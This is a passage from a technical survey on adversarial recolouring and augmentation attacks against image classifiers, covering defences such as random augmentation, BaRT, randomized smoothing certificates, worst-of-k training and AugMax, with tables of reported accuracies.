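| CIFAR-10, worst chain found | 56.5% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| CamVid, unaltered | 86.2% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| CamVid, worst chain found | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 82.2% |

In the best published result for random augmentation against a search-based attack, augmentation alone achieved 94% of the improvement from evolutionary-search training on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CamVid. In ImageNet-UA, AugMix, which used different distortions in training from those in the test, achieved only about 15% of the improvement from adversarial training.

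Searching during training still helped. On CIFAR-10, the worst chain found lowered accuracy by 8 points for the randomly augmented network and by only 3 for the network trained with evolutionary search. Training with random search did hardly better than random augmentation on CIFAR-10, and its result varied by 5 points between training runs, so that difference is not meaningful. The 56.5% for standard training is also rough, with a spread of 15 points over three runs.

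Developers have largely stopped searching for augmentations to improve ordinary accuracy. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) describes how RandAugment, which has only two settings, matched AutoAugment's elaborate search, and how TrivialAugment then dropped the search and picked one operation at random for each picture. These comparisons measure the average case, so they would not show a difference of a few points in accuracy under the worst chain.

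Volpi and Murino also attacked a widely used face detector without retraining it. It found the face in 87.8% of unaltered photographs.

| Length of chain | Worst of 15,000 random chains | Worst chain from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Three operations | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Five operations | 51.6% | 17.4% |

Evolutionary search tried only about 6,000 chains in its six runs. Its lead over random search grew from 8 points with three operations to 34 with five, as the number of choices rose. Some of the detector's failures may not count against it, because it tended to fail when a nose or another feature was no longer visible. Volpi and Murino limited the strength of each operation but did not check whether people could still recognise the result.

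### One chain for every picture

All these searches look for one chain that does the most damage when applied to every test picture. An attacker who can choose a different chain for each picture does at least as much damage:

$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x))=y\}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x))=y\}\Big],$$

where $T$ runs over the allowed chains. Volpi and Murino estimate the left side, while worst-case accuracy is the right side. The two can be far apart. If every picture has its own 4-degree arc of failing hues and the arcs are spread evenly over the wheel, any one hue fools about 1.1% of the pictures. The left side is then 98.9% and the right side zero.

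The left side is a suitable measure for a change that affects all pictures alike, such as dusk or a faulty camera, which is mainly what Volpi and Murino had in mind. For an attacker who edits pictures one at a time, the 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be much too high. Hosseini and Poovendran searched separately for each picture, and their augmented network kept only 69.1% accuracy even though the search had just two parameters. The networks and colour changes differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of searching per picture, though such a search probably does lower accuracy.

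### Random channel mixing

*Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty, tests a family with nine parameters. Each new colour channel is a weighted sum of the three old ones:

$$\begin{aligned}R'&=\tfrac{s}{3}(\alpha_1R+\alpha_2G+\alpha_3B)+b,\\ G'&=\tfrac{s}{3}(\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3B)+b,\\ B'&=\tfrac{s}{3}(\gamma_1R+\gamma_2G+\gamma_3B)+b.\end{aligned}$$

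The nine weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the same nine apply to every pixel of a picture. The constants $s$ and $b$ keep the brightness reasonable; on CIFAR-10 they are 2 and 0. With weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for red, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for green, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 for blue, an orange pixel with the values 200, 100 and 50 becomes 103, 160 and 70, which is green. Most draws give less colourful results, because all nine weights come from the same range, so the three new channels tend to be similar and the picture becomes greyer.

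Kantipudi and colleagues call this an attack, although it involves no optimization. They measured accuracy with new weights for each picture, then added pictures mixed in the same way to the training set and measured it again. In a separate test, they tried 30 sets of weights, applying each set to all test pictures, and recorded the lowest accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy before and after the additional training.

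| Data set and network | Unaltered | Random mixing per picture | Worst of 30 mixings for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 75.9% → 90.9% | 53.6% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.7% → 90.6% | 56.5% → 88.7% | 37.8% → 88.2% |
| Caltech256, VGG19 | 50.4% → 52.6% | 28.0% → 40.1% | 16.1% → 31.0% |
| Caltech256, ResNet18 | 66.7% → 64.9% | 41.6% → 63.4% | 14.8% → 60.7% |
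| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.2% → 59.7% | 26.7% → 51.8% | 13.0% → 49.2% |

The last column comes closest to a search, as a small version of Volpi and Murino's random search with 30 tries, and it also shows large gains. Before the additional training, DenseNet121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 38% to 78% depending on the mixing. Afterwards it ranged from 88% to 90%, so none of the 30 mixings remained especially harmful. VGG19 recovered much less accuracy on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories.

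None of this shows how the networks would do if an attacker chose the weights for each picture. Kantipudi and colleagues ran the test with fresh weights per picture 30 times. They could have made a first estimate from those runs by counting the pictures that a network got right all 30 times, but they report only the accuracy of each run. A stronger test would adjust the nine weights by gradient steps, much as Natural Color Fool does.

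The gains depended on the kind of change used in training. When Kantipudi and colleagues trained networks on small adversarial pixel changes instead, the networks became less robust to channel mixing than they were with no additional training.

### Coloured films

*Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) describes an attack that puts a transparent coloured film in front of the camera and needs no access to the image file. The attacker sets four parameters, the film's red, green and blue values and one of four intensities from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives about 67 million possible films. An evolutionary search picks a film for each picture, using only the network's answer and its confidence in the right class. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. Printed films held in front of a phone camera worked in 86.7% of 105 outdoor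 photographs.

As a defence, Hu and Shi retrained ResNet-50 on 1.35 million film-covered pictures. It then scored above 95% on such pictures, so the defence appears almost completely effective.

The 95% result is much weaker evidence than it looks. The paper calls the defence adversarial training, but it took the training films from a fixed list of 27 colours, all at intensity 0.4, instead of searching for them. The colours are apparently the same ones that Hu and Shi used for their coloured overlays. Hu and Shi don't report searching for new films against the retrained network, so the 95% doesn't measure what the original attack would now achieve. The attacker may also use stronger films than any in the training set. Before retraining, films of intensity 0.4 fooled the network on 54.6% of the pictures, and films of intensity 0.6 fooled it on 82.1%.

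The 95% figure is also suspicious because the original network scored only about 85.8% on the same pictures without any film, and a coloured film should not make a photograph easier to classify. Hu and Shi describe no separate set of test pictures for the retrained network. If they tested it on pictures it had trained on, memorization could account for much of the 95%.

The defence may still work to some extent, because 27 films cover this small family fairly well. Their red, green and blue values are 0, 127 or 255, so any other colour is within 64 steps of one of them in each channel. At intensity 0.4, with the usual way of blending a film into a picture, that difference shrinks to at most 26 steps out of 255 in the final image. This could be tested with nine values per colour channel and four intensities, which make 2,916 films, few enough to try them all on each of a thousand held-out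 pictures.

### Counting the draws

Coverage can get exponentially harder as parameters are added. Suppose a network fails on some picture only when each of $d$ parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range. One random draw hits this region with probability $10^{-d}$. Training for 90 epochs, a common length on ImageNet, gives the picture 90 draws, which hit the region $90 \times 10^{-d}$ times on average.

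| Parameters | Chance of a hit per draw | Expected hits in 90 epochs | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000000009 | 0.0000009% |

With one parameter, such as hue, the network trains on the failing region about nine times. With two, it may or may not train on it at all. With ten, it almost certainly won't, and even a thousand times as many epochs would give only 0.000009 expected hits. The attacks that adjust thousands of numbers have far more parameters than any row of this table.

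An attacker who guesses at random faces the same odds. With two parameters, a thousand random tries will almost certainly find the region, but with five they have only a 1% chance. That fits the results of the 1,000-try random searches, which worked well on hue and saturation and poorly on distortions with many parameters. But an attacker can also use the loss to guide the search, which random augmentation does not do. If the loss rises a little whenever any one parameter enters the bad tenth of its range, the attacker can try ten values of the first parameter, keep the best, and move on to the next. Ten parameters then take 100 tries instead of ten billion.

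### Networks generalize between draws

A network does not need to see every recolouring, because it learns from a slightly greener truck how to handle a much greener one, and from green trucks something about green cars. Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs involves over 100 million random draws, about a thousand of which fall in a given five-parameter region. If different pictures fail in the same region, the network can learn from all of those draws, even though any one picture will probably never be drawn there.

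Volpi and Murino's results support this reply. Their CIFAR-10 experiment left out solarize and greyscale, which leaves 190 choices per step and about 250 billion chains of five. In 200 epochs, random augmentation can draw at most ten million of them, or one in 25,000. It still raised accuracy under the worst chain found, from 56.5% to 86.2%. The networks trained with evolutionary search saw only about a hundred different chains and did even better. Many chains look almost alike, so a hundred well-chosen ones may represent a much larger part of the family.

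The table of hits is therefore an illustration, not a bound on what random augmentation can do. The failing region could also be larger than a tenth of each range, or there could be many such regions. But generalization has limits. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random pixel noise, drawn fresh throughout training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was still zero.

Theory gives one reason why generalization might fail for pixel noise. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, studied the margin, the distance from the training points to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. They asked what margin random noise guarantees if all one knows is that the classifier gets every original and every noisy copy right. For linear classifiers with $n$ noisy copies of size $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the guaranteed margin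 is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. With ten million noisy copies and $\delta=0.01$, the guaranteed margin is at most 12% of the size of the noise. The formula allows a margin as large as the noise only if $n$, the number of copies, has more than 660 digits. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction that matters, so the noisy copies hardly test that direction.

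Rajput and colleagues also found that this can be avoided by making the noise much larger than the desired margin. If the noise size is well chosen, the number of copies per picture only has to grow with a power of $d$, but noise that is too large mixes up the classes. A hue range can't be wider than the whole colour wheel, so it can't be enlarged beyond that, but it doesn't need to be because hue is a single parameter. The guarantee is also pessimistic, since it covers the worst classifier that fits the data, and actual training may find a better one. These results are for added noise and fairly simple classifiers, not for neural networks and recolouring.

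An attacker with fewer parameters also tends to need larger changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can move a picture only along $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. For a linear classifier, and for a curved one if the curvature is small, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as with all directions available. On a CIFAR-10 picture the factor is about 3 with 300 directions and 16 with 12, although the estimate is less exact for small $m$. An unrestricted hue shift allows large changes. Classifiers may well be more sensitive to colour than the formula suggests, because colour directions are not random and classifiers use colour to tell classes apart.

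### Testing every setting

When a family has only one parameter, a tester can sometimes test every setting instead of sampling. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, used the fact that pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding a constant to all of them can produce at most 511 different pictures, one for each whole number from −255 to 255. Multiplying them all by a constant, which changes the contrast, needs at most 65,536 settings. If a model gives acceptable answers for every setting in a family, no attack within that family can succeed on that picture. Testing every picture this way gives the exact worst-case accuracy.

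Covering every setting soon takes a lot of computation. Brightness and contrast together can require up to 33 million settings per picture. But covering every shift in hue alone is feasible, since software that stores hue in a single byte has only 256 possible shifts.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen vision systems with twelve kinds of change, including blur, rotation, brightness and contrast. On average, they could confirm that a system was safe for only 31.7% of the images. They found up to 64.8 times as many failures as gradient-based methods did. Retraining on the failures reduced their number by up to 60.2%.

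## Voting over random recolourings at prediction time

Random augmentation normally stops when training ends. The finished network always gives the same picture the same answer, so an attacker who has found a hue at which it fails will succeed every time. A developer can also make many randomly recoloured copies of each picture at prediction time, classify them all and return the most common answer. The attacker still chooses the original picture but no longer controls the colours the network receives.

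Suppose again that a network misclassifies a truck only in a 4-degree arc of the colour wheel, and that an attacker has shifted the truck's hue into that arc. The developer makes many copies of the attacked picture, each shifted by a random angle drawn from the whole wheel. Because hue is circular, the copies are spread evenly around the wheel whatever hue the attacker chose. The network classifies about 98.9% of them correctly, so "truck" wins the vote. Apart from rounding and sampling error, no hue shift by the attacker can change this result.

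Training on random hues is still necessary, because the vote will be wrong if the network misclassifies most of the recoloured copies. Voting also discards hue as evidence, which makes lemons and oranges harder to tell apart.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Most alterations are not circular like hue, so a random one does not simply cancel the attacker's. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried to make up for this with variety in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 kinds of alteration, including blur, noise, swirls and JPEG compression. Several change colours by converting the picture to HSV, LAB or another colour space, adding random noise there and converting it back. BaRT applies up to ten alterations to each picture, in random order and at random strengths. Each is easy to defeat on its own, but the attacker needs a change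 that survives nearly all the combinations.

BaRT makes PGD harder because the gradient changes with every random draw and some alterations have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues therefore averaged the attack's gradients over up to 40 draws and used gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate the alterations. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the defence raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy under attack from 0% to 36%, while clean accuracy fell from 76% to 65%. The paper's headline claim of a 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with an adversarially trained network's 1.5%.

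Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| How the attack obtains gradients for the alterations | BaRT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| From imitating networks | 52.3% |
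| By pretending that the alterations do nothing | 36.5% |
| Exactly where possible, otherwise from imitating networks | 25.2% |

The attack worked better when it ignored the alterations than when it used the networks that imitated them. This is partly because each pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, whereas cropping and enlarging a picture can move pixels much further.

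Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only alterations with usable gradients and searching automatically for the best settings. They also improved the attack, mainly by making its gradient estimates less noisy. For example, the improved attack averages the network's class scores over several random draws before computing the loss, and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

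| Accuracy of the tuned defence | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over draws | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Earlier standard attack on randomized defences | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

For comparison, PGD adversarial training without random alterations kept 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack does badly here partly because it usually stops at the first misclassification, which may result from one unlucky random draw. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defence works.

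These percentages are averages over fresh random draws. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer would succeed even more often.

All of these tests used L-infinity attacks, and none of the attacks searched for a recolouring, so we don't know how well BaRT's colour alterations withstand one. They might do better against a hue shift, which has only one parameter to cover. But the fall from 70.8% to 6.3%, with no change to the defence, is a good reason to want a proof of robustness instead of a test against another attack.

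### A guarantee for one brightness shift

Randomized smoothing provides such proofs. It takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the picture, using alterations from a known distribution, and calculates how far an attacker can move the picture before the result might change. It works with any classifier without modification (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). The original version adds random noise to every pixel. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended it to changes such as brightness and contrast.

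Suppose an attacker adds the same number $b$ to every pixel value of a picture $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer adds random brightness shifts $\varepsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and takes a vote. The network $h$ then sees copies of the form $x+b+\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the set of total shifts $s$ for which $h(x+s)$ is the right class. Without an attack, the right class receives the share

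$$p=P(\varepsilon\in S)$$

of the votes. With the attack, it receives $P(b+\varepsilon\in S)$.

The developer can estimate $p$ but doesn't know $S$, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible $S$. Take $b>0$. The attack moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to $b$, which multiplies the probability density at $s$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2bs-b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor grows with $s$, so the attack does most harm if the network fails at every shift above some threshold $t$ and at none below it. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The threshold must satisfy $\Phi(t/\sigma)=p$, which gives $t=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The right class's share under attack is then

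$$P(b+\varepsilon\le t)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac b\sigma\right).$$

It stays above one half as long as $b$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The same argument works for darkening, so the prediction is safe for every shift with

$$|b|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.2$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.47, or about 119 steps out of 255. The radius falls to 0.26 with $p=0.9$ and to 0.05 with $p=0.6$.

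Failures confined to a narrow range of recolourings matter much less under a vote. If the network fails only in a band of brightness shifts 0.01 wide, an attacker can beat a single prediction by choosing a shift inside the band. When the vote is taken over random brightness shifts with $\sigma=0.2$, at most 2% of the votes fall in the band, whatever shift the attacker chooses.

### Sampling and clipping

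Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 random draws per picture. They replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the true share falls below it with a probability of at most 0.1%. If 99% of the draws are right, the bound is about 98.9% and the radius shrinks only from 0.47 to 0.46. The number of draws matters more when the network is right on nearly every draw. If every draw is right, 100 draws give a bound of just 93.3% and a radius of 0.30, while 100,000 draws give a radius of 0.76.

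Clipping is a more serious problem, because an ordinary image file can't store values below 0 or above 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 and the attacker adds 0.3. The file stores 1 instead of 1.2. If the developer's random shift is −0.3, the two shifts should cancel, but the result is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The total shift is no longer $b+\varepsilon$ for every pixel, and the proof fails. Clipping the copies after adding $\varepsilon$ doesn't affect the proof, because it counts as the first step of the classifier.

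Li and colleagues define the attacker's brightness and contrast changes without clipping. Their guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover a brightened photograph saved as an ordinary file if any pixel value was clipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, a brightness shift of 0.4 clips every value above 0.6, and most photographs contain such values. They suggest treating the clipping limits as further parameters, but their published figures don't include this.

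### Certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the voting classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label stays the same across the whole range of changes. It is a lower estimate of worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper estimate. Li and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of random changes used in the vote, then measured certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on 500 pictures per dataset.

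| Changes of up to 40% | Undefended, under attack | Voting, no attack | Voting, under attack | Voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 42.6% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 9.6% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

For brightness on ImageNet, the classifier's worst-case accuracy on these pictures is between 70.0% and 70.4%, ignoring sampling error. The vote used $\sigma=0.4$, so the guarantee covered a picture if the correct class received more than 84.1% of the votes.

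The undefended networks may look worse than they would in practice, because unclipped brightening produces pixel values that they never saw in training.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with AugMix on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions and on a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast.

| | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet certified |
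|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.9% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 65.6% | 0.4% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| TSS | 67.4% | 58.2% | 21.9% | 32.8% |

AugMix does better than TSS on ImageNet-C but has no certified accuracy on ImageNet. A certificate can fail to cover a picture that is safe, so the AugMix network may still resist attack on some pictures.

### Contrast, gamma, hue and saturation

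Contrast complicates the proof because it rescales whatever came before. Li and colleagues write a combined change as $e^k(x+b)$. If the attacker uses $k$ and $b$ and the developer then adds a random $k'$ and $b'$, the network sees

$$e^{k'}\big(e^k(x+b)+b'\big)=e^{k+k'}\big(x+b+e^{-k}b'\big).$$

The result is still one contrast change and one brightness change, but the attacker's contrast change has stretched or shrunk the random brightness shift. The proof accounts for this by lowering the guaranteed vote share, which is partly why certified accuracies are lower for the combination.

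Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power, which leaves black and white unchanged and so avoids clipping. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their powers. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) gave the first certificates for gamma correction. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) later certified 66% accuracy on ImageNet for powers between 1 and 2. Its method limits how fast the vote can change as the attacker changes the parameter. For brightness, it reached 69%, compared with 68% for TSS in the same test, so a better proof for brightness has little left to gain.

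Hue and saturation have a different kind of guarantee. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certified CIFAR-10 accuracy under hue shifts, joint changes of saturation and brightness, and separate scaling of red, green and blue. They need only one randomly altered copy per picture and no vote. If the attacker's changes have an average size of $d$ over the whole dataset, and the random changes are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy falls by at most

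$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

If the average change is half as large as $\sigma$, accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points. The attacker may change some pictures a lot and others not at all, so the guarantee covers accuracy over the dataset but not the answer for any particular truck.

No new certified accuracies for colour changes seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and it presents smoothing in its original form, which adds noise to every pixel.

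### Why free recolouring and texture are out of reach

The brightness proof works because an attacker's shift followed by a random shift is itself a shift. Few other recolourings have this property. Applying one four-piece colour curve after another generally gives a curve with more than four pieces, which falls outside the original family. Style transfer is worse, because applying it twice is not equivalent to any single style transfer with known parameters.

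Approximation can sometimes help with changes that don't combine exactly, such as rotation. Rotating a picture twice differs slightly from rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation has to estimate new pixel values. Li and colleagues handle this by checking many closely spaced angles and using random pixel noise to cover the gaps between them. On ImageNet, this certified 30.4% accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees. With more parameters like the angle, there are soon too many points to check. *GSmooth* (2022) extended certificates to zoom blur and pixelation, but these changes also have few parameters.

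Even if free recolourings did combine neatly, their many parameters would shrink the guarantee. For $m$ parameters with the same $\sigma$, the brightness condition becomes

$$\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_m^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the attacker changes all $m$ parameters by the same amount, the largest safe change to each is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt m$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $p=0.99$, this is 0.47 for one parameter and 0.13 for the twelve in Natural Color Fool. For the roughly 49,000 parameters in ReColorAdv it is 0.002, about half a step on a 255-step colour scale, while the attack can change colours by up to 0.06.

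A proof that covered a change of 0.06 in every ReColorAdv parameter would need random changes with a $\sigma$ of about 5.7, nearly six times the whole colour scale. Independent changes of that size would leave almost nothing of the picture to classify. ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty ties neighbouring colours together, so a proof that used this restriction might need less randomness.

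## Training on the hardest augmentation, and adding augmentation to adversarial training

Voting over recoloured copies takes extra computation for every picture the system classifies. A developer can instead use that computation during training, by drawing several random alterations of each training picture and keeping the one the current network handles worst. The methods below search separately for each picture, unlike Volpi and Murino, who searched for chains of alterations that harm the network across many pictures. A developer can also start from adversarial training against small pixel changes, which already includes a strong search, and add variety with colour jitter, AutoAugment or PixMix.

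### The worst of ten random draws

In worst-of-k training, the program draws $k$ random alterations of a picture, computes the loss for each and trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k\sim r}\Big[\max_{i\le k}L(f_w(A(x,\delta_i)),y)\Big].$$

Training on the hardest of $k$ random augmentations is the same as random augmentation when $k=1$, and approaches the objective of adversarial training as $k$ grows. It needs no gradients with respect to the alteration, so it suits families of alterations where gradient attacks get stuck. Engstrom and colleagues used $k=10$, which made training take about six times as long.

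For a picture with a 4-degree arc of failing hues, a single random hue falls in the arc with probability 1.1%, and at least one of ten does with probability 10.6%. When one does, it has by far the highest loss, so the network trains on it. This raises the picture's average training loss from 0.06 to about 0.5. But ten draws can raise the chance of a hit at most tenfold. If failures occupy a tenth of each parameter's range, covering five parameters with the worst of ten draws is therefore about as hard as covering four with single draws.

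Engstrom and colleagues compared random and worst-of-10 training on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. They attacked each network with the grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift.

| | Standard training | Random alterations | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, grid attack | 26.0% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 92.6% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
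| CIFAR-10, one random alteration | 60.9% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, grid attack | 2.8% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.0% | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, one random alteration | 63.4% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, grid attack | 31.4% | 32.9% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the two augmented networks differ by 1.5 points under a random alteration but by 10 points under the grid attack. Training with random augmentation alone achieves 98% of the improvement from worst-of-10 training on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, similar to Volpi and Murino's results. On ImageNet, it achieves only 7% of the improvement.

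The ImageNet result is odd because the randomly trained network lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered pictures but did better on randomly rotated ones, while the worst-of-10 network, which also trained on rotated pictures, lost nothing. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this, and the cause may also explain part of the 20-point gap between the two networks under attack. It can't easily explain the whole gap, because the randomly trained network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 69% for the worst-of-10 network.

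The advantage of worst-of-10 training over random training on CIFAR-10 also depends on how many parameters the attacker controls. When the attacker can only rotate the picture, random training reaches 76.3% accuracy and worst-of-10 training 81.8%. This 5.5-point gap is about half the gap with all three parameters. Combining worst-of-10 training with voting over random rotations and shifts at prediction time raised accuracy under the grid attack to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

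These tests are purely geometric, so the size of the benefit for colour is still unknown. The experiment would be easy to repeat with recolourings, because hue, saturation and brightness also make three parameters.

### AugMax: random operations, optimized weights

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, start from AugMix and search over only part of it. The operations, their strengths and the lengths of the three chains stay random. The program then looks for the mixture of the results that is hardest for the current network. For each training picture it

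1. draws three chains and applies them, exactly as AugMix does;
2. sets the original picture's share $m$ and the chains' weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ at random;
3. takes up to ten gradient steps (five on ImageNet) that change $m$ and the weights to raise the loss;
4. stops as soon as the network misclassifies the mixture.

To keep the weights positive and their sum at 1, the search works on three unrestricted numbers $p_i$ and sets

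$$w_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{e^{p_1}+e^{p_2}+e^{p_3}}.$$

Each step moves $m$ and every $p_i$ up or down by 0.1. The search has three degrees of freedom, one for $m$ and two for the weights.

The orange pixel from the AugMix example, with values of 200, 100 and 50, turns green when solarized. With equal weights and $m=0.5$, the mixture is a light brown with a hue of 26 degrees. If the network would do worst on green, ten steps can lower $m$ to 0 and raise the solarized chain's weight from a third to 79%, which gives 77, 102 and 56, a dull green with a hue of 93 degrees. With the five steps used on ImageNet, the weight would reach only 58%. AugMax can undo much of the averaging that pulls AugMix's colours back towards the original, but it can't produce colours outside the range spanned by the original and the three altered copies.

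The network trains on the original picture $x$ and the hard mixture $x^*$ together, with the consistency loss from AugMix added:

$$\tfrac12\big[L(f(x),y)+L(f(x^*),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x),f(x^*)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is an ordinary AugMix version of the same picture. Unlike in AugMix, the label now applies directly to an altered picture as well.

Wang and colleagues found that AugMax brought little benefit with the usual normalization layers. Batch normalization rescales each feature in a network by its average and spread over a batch of pictures, and these statistics differ between original pictures and hard mixtures. Their replacement, DuBIN, applies batch normalization to half of the features, with separate statistics for originals and mixtures. It applies instance normalization, which uses the average and spread within each picture, to the other half. Earlier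 work that they cite found that instance normalization makes features less sensitive to colour and style, so DuBIN itself might help against recolouring.

An ablation with a Wide ResNet separates the layer from the search:

| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | AugMix, usual layers | AugMix, DuBIN | AugMax, DuBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 64.6% | 65.0% | 66.4% |

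The search accounts for a little over half of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and about three quarters on CIFAR-100-C. With the larger ResNeXt-29 network, AugMax with DuBIN beat AugMix by 3.0 and 3.5 points. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18's mCE fell only slightly, from 83.1 to 82.6. AugMax took about one and a half times as long per epoch as AugMix, while PGD adversarial training took ten times as long.

More searching did not always improve accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. A ResNet-18 scored 62.7% with AugMix and 64.0% with AugMax, which searches over the mixing weights. When Wang and colleagues instead kept the weights random and chose the worst of five sets of operation strengths, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Searching over both weights and strengths and adding a pixel-warping attack lowered it to 38.7%, below the 48.5% of a network trained with only flips and shifts. But CIFAR-100-C measures average-case accuracy,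 and the networks trained with harder searches might have done better under an attack.

The only attack in the paper is geometric, the worst of ten random rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under this attack was 30.3% with standard training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. Ten random tries make a weak attack, and AugMix's operations already include rotation and shifting. A natural colour attack, which Wang and colleagues did not test, would optimize the mixture of solarized, equalized and autocontrasted images against the network.

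### Random and adversarial mixing of learned colours

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) search mainly over changes in colour in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. They use StyleGAN, an image generator that builds a picture from layers of "styles". The coarse styles set large features such as the pose of a face, and the fine styles mainly set the colour scheme. For each training picture, the program finds styles from which StyleGAN can rebuild it. It then keeps the coarse styles and replaces the fine ones, so the picture gets new colours and keeps its label.

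RandMix draws the new fine styles at random. AdvMix starts from up to five random draws and adjusts each by gradient steps, within a small neighbourhood of the draw, until the classifier makes a mistake.

Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods on coloured MNIST digits. In the training set each digit had its own typical colour, so a classifier could learn to recognise a colour instead of a shape. In the test set the colours were random. In one version, they used only red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, and varied how often the generator had seen each colour.

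| Digits used to train the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
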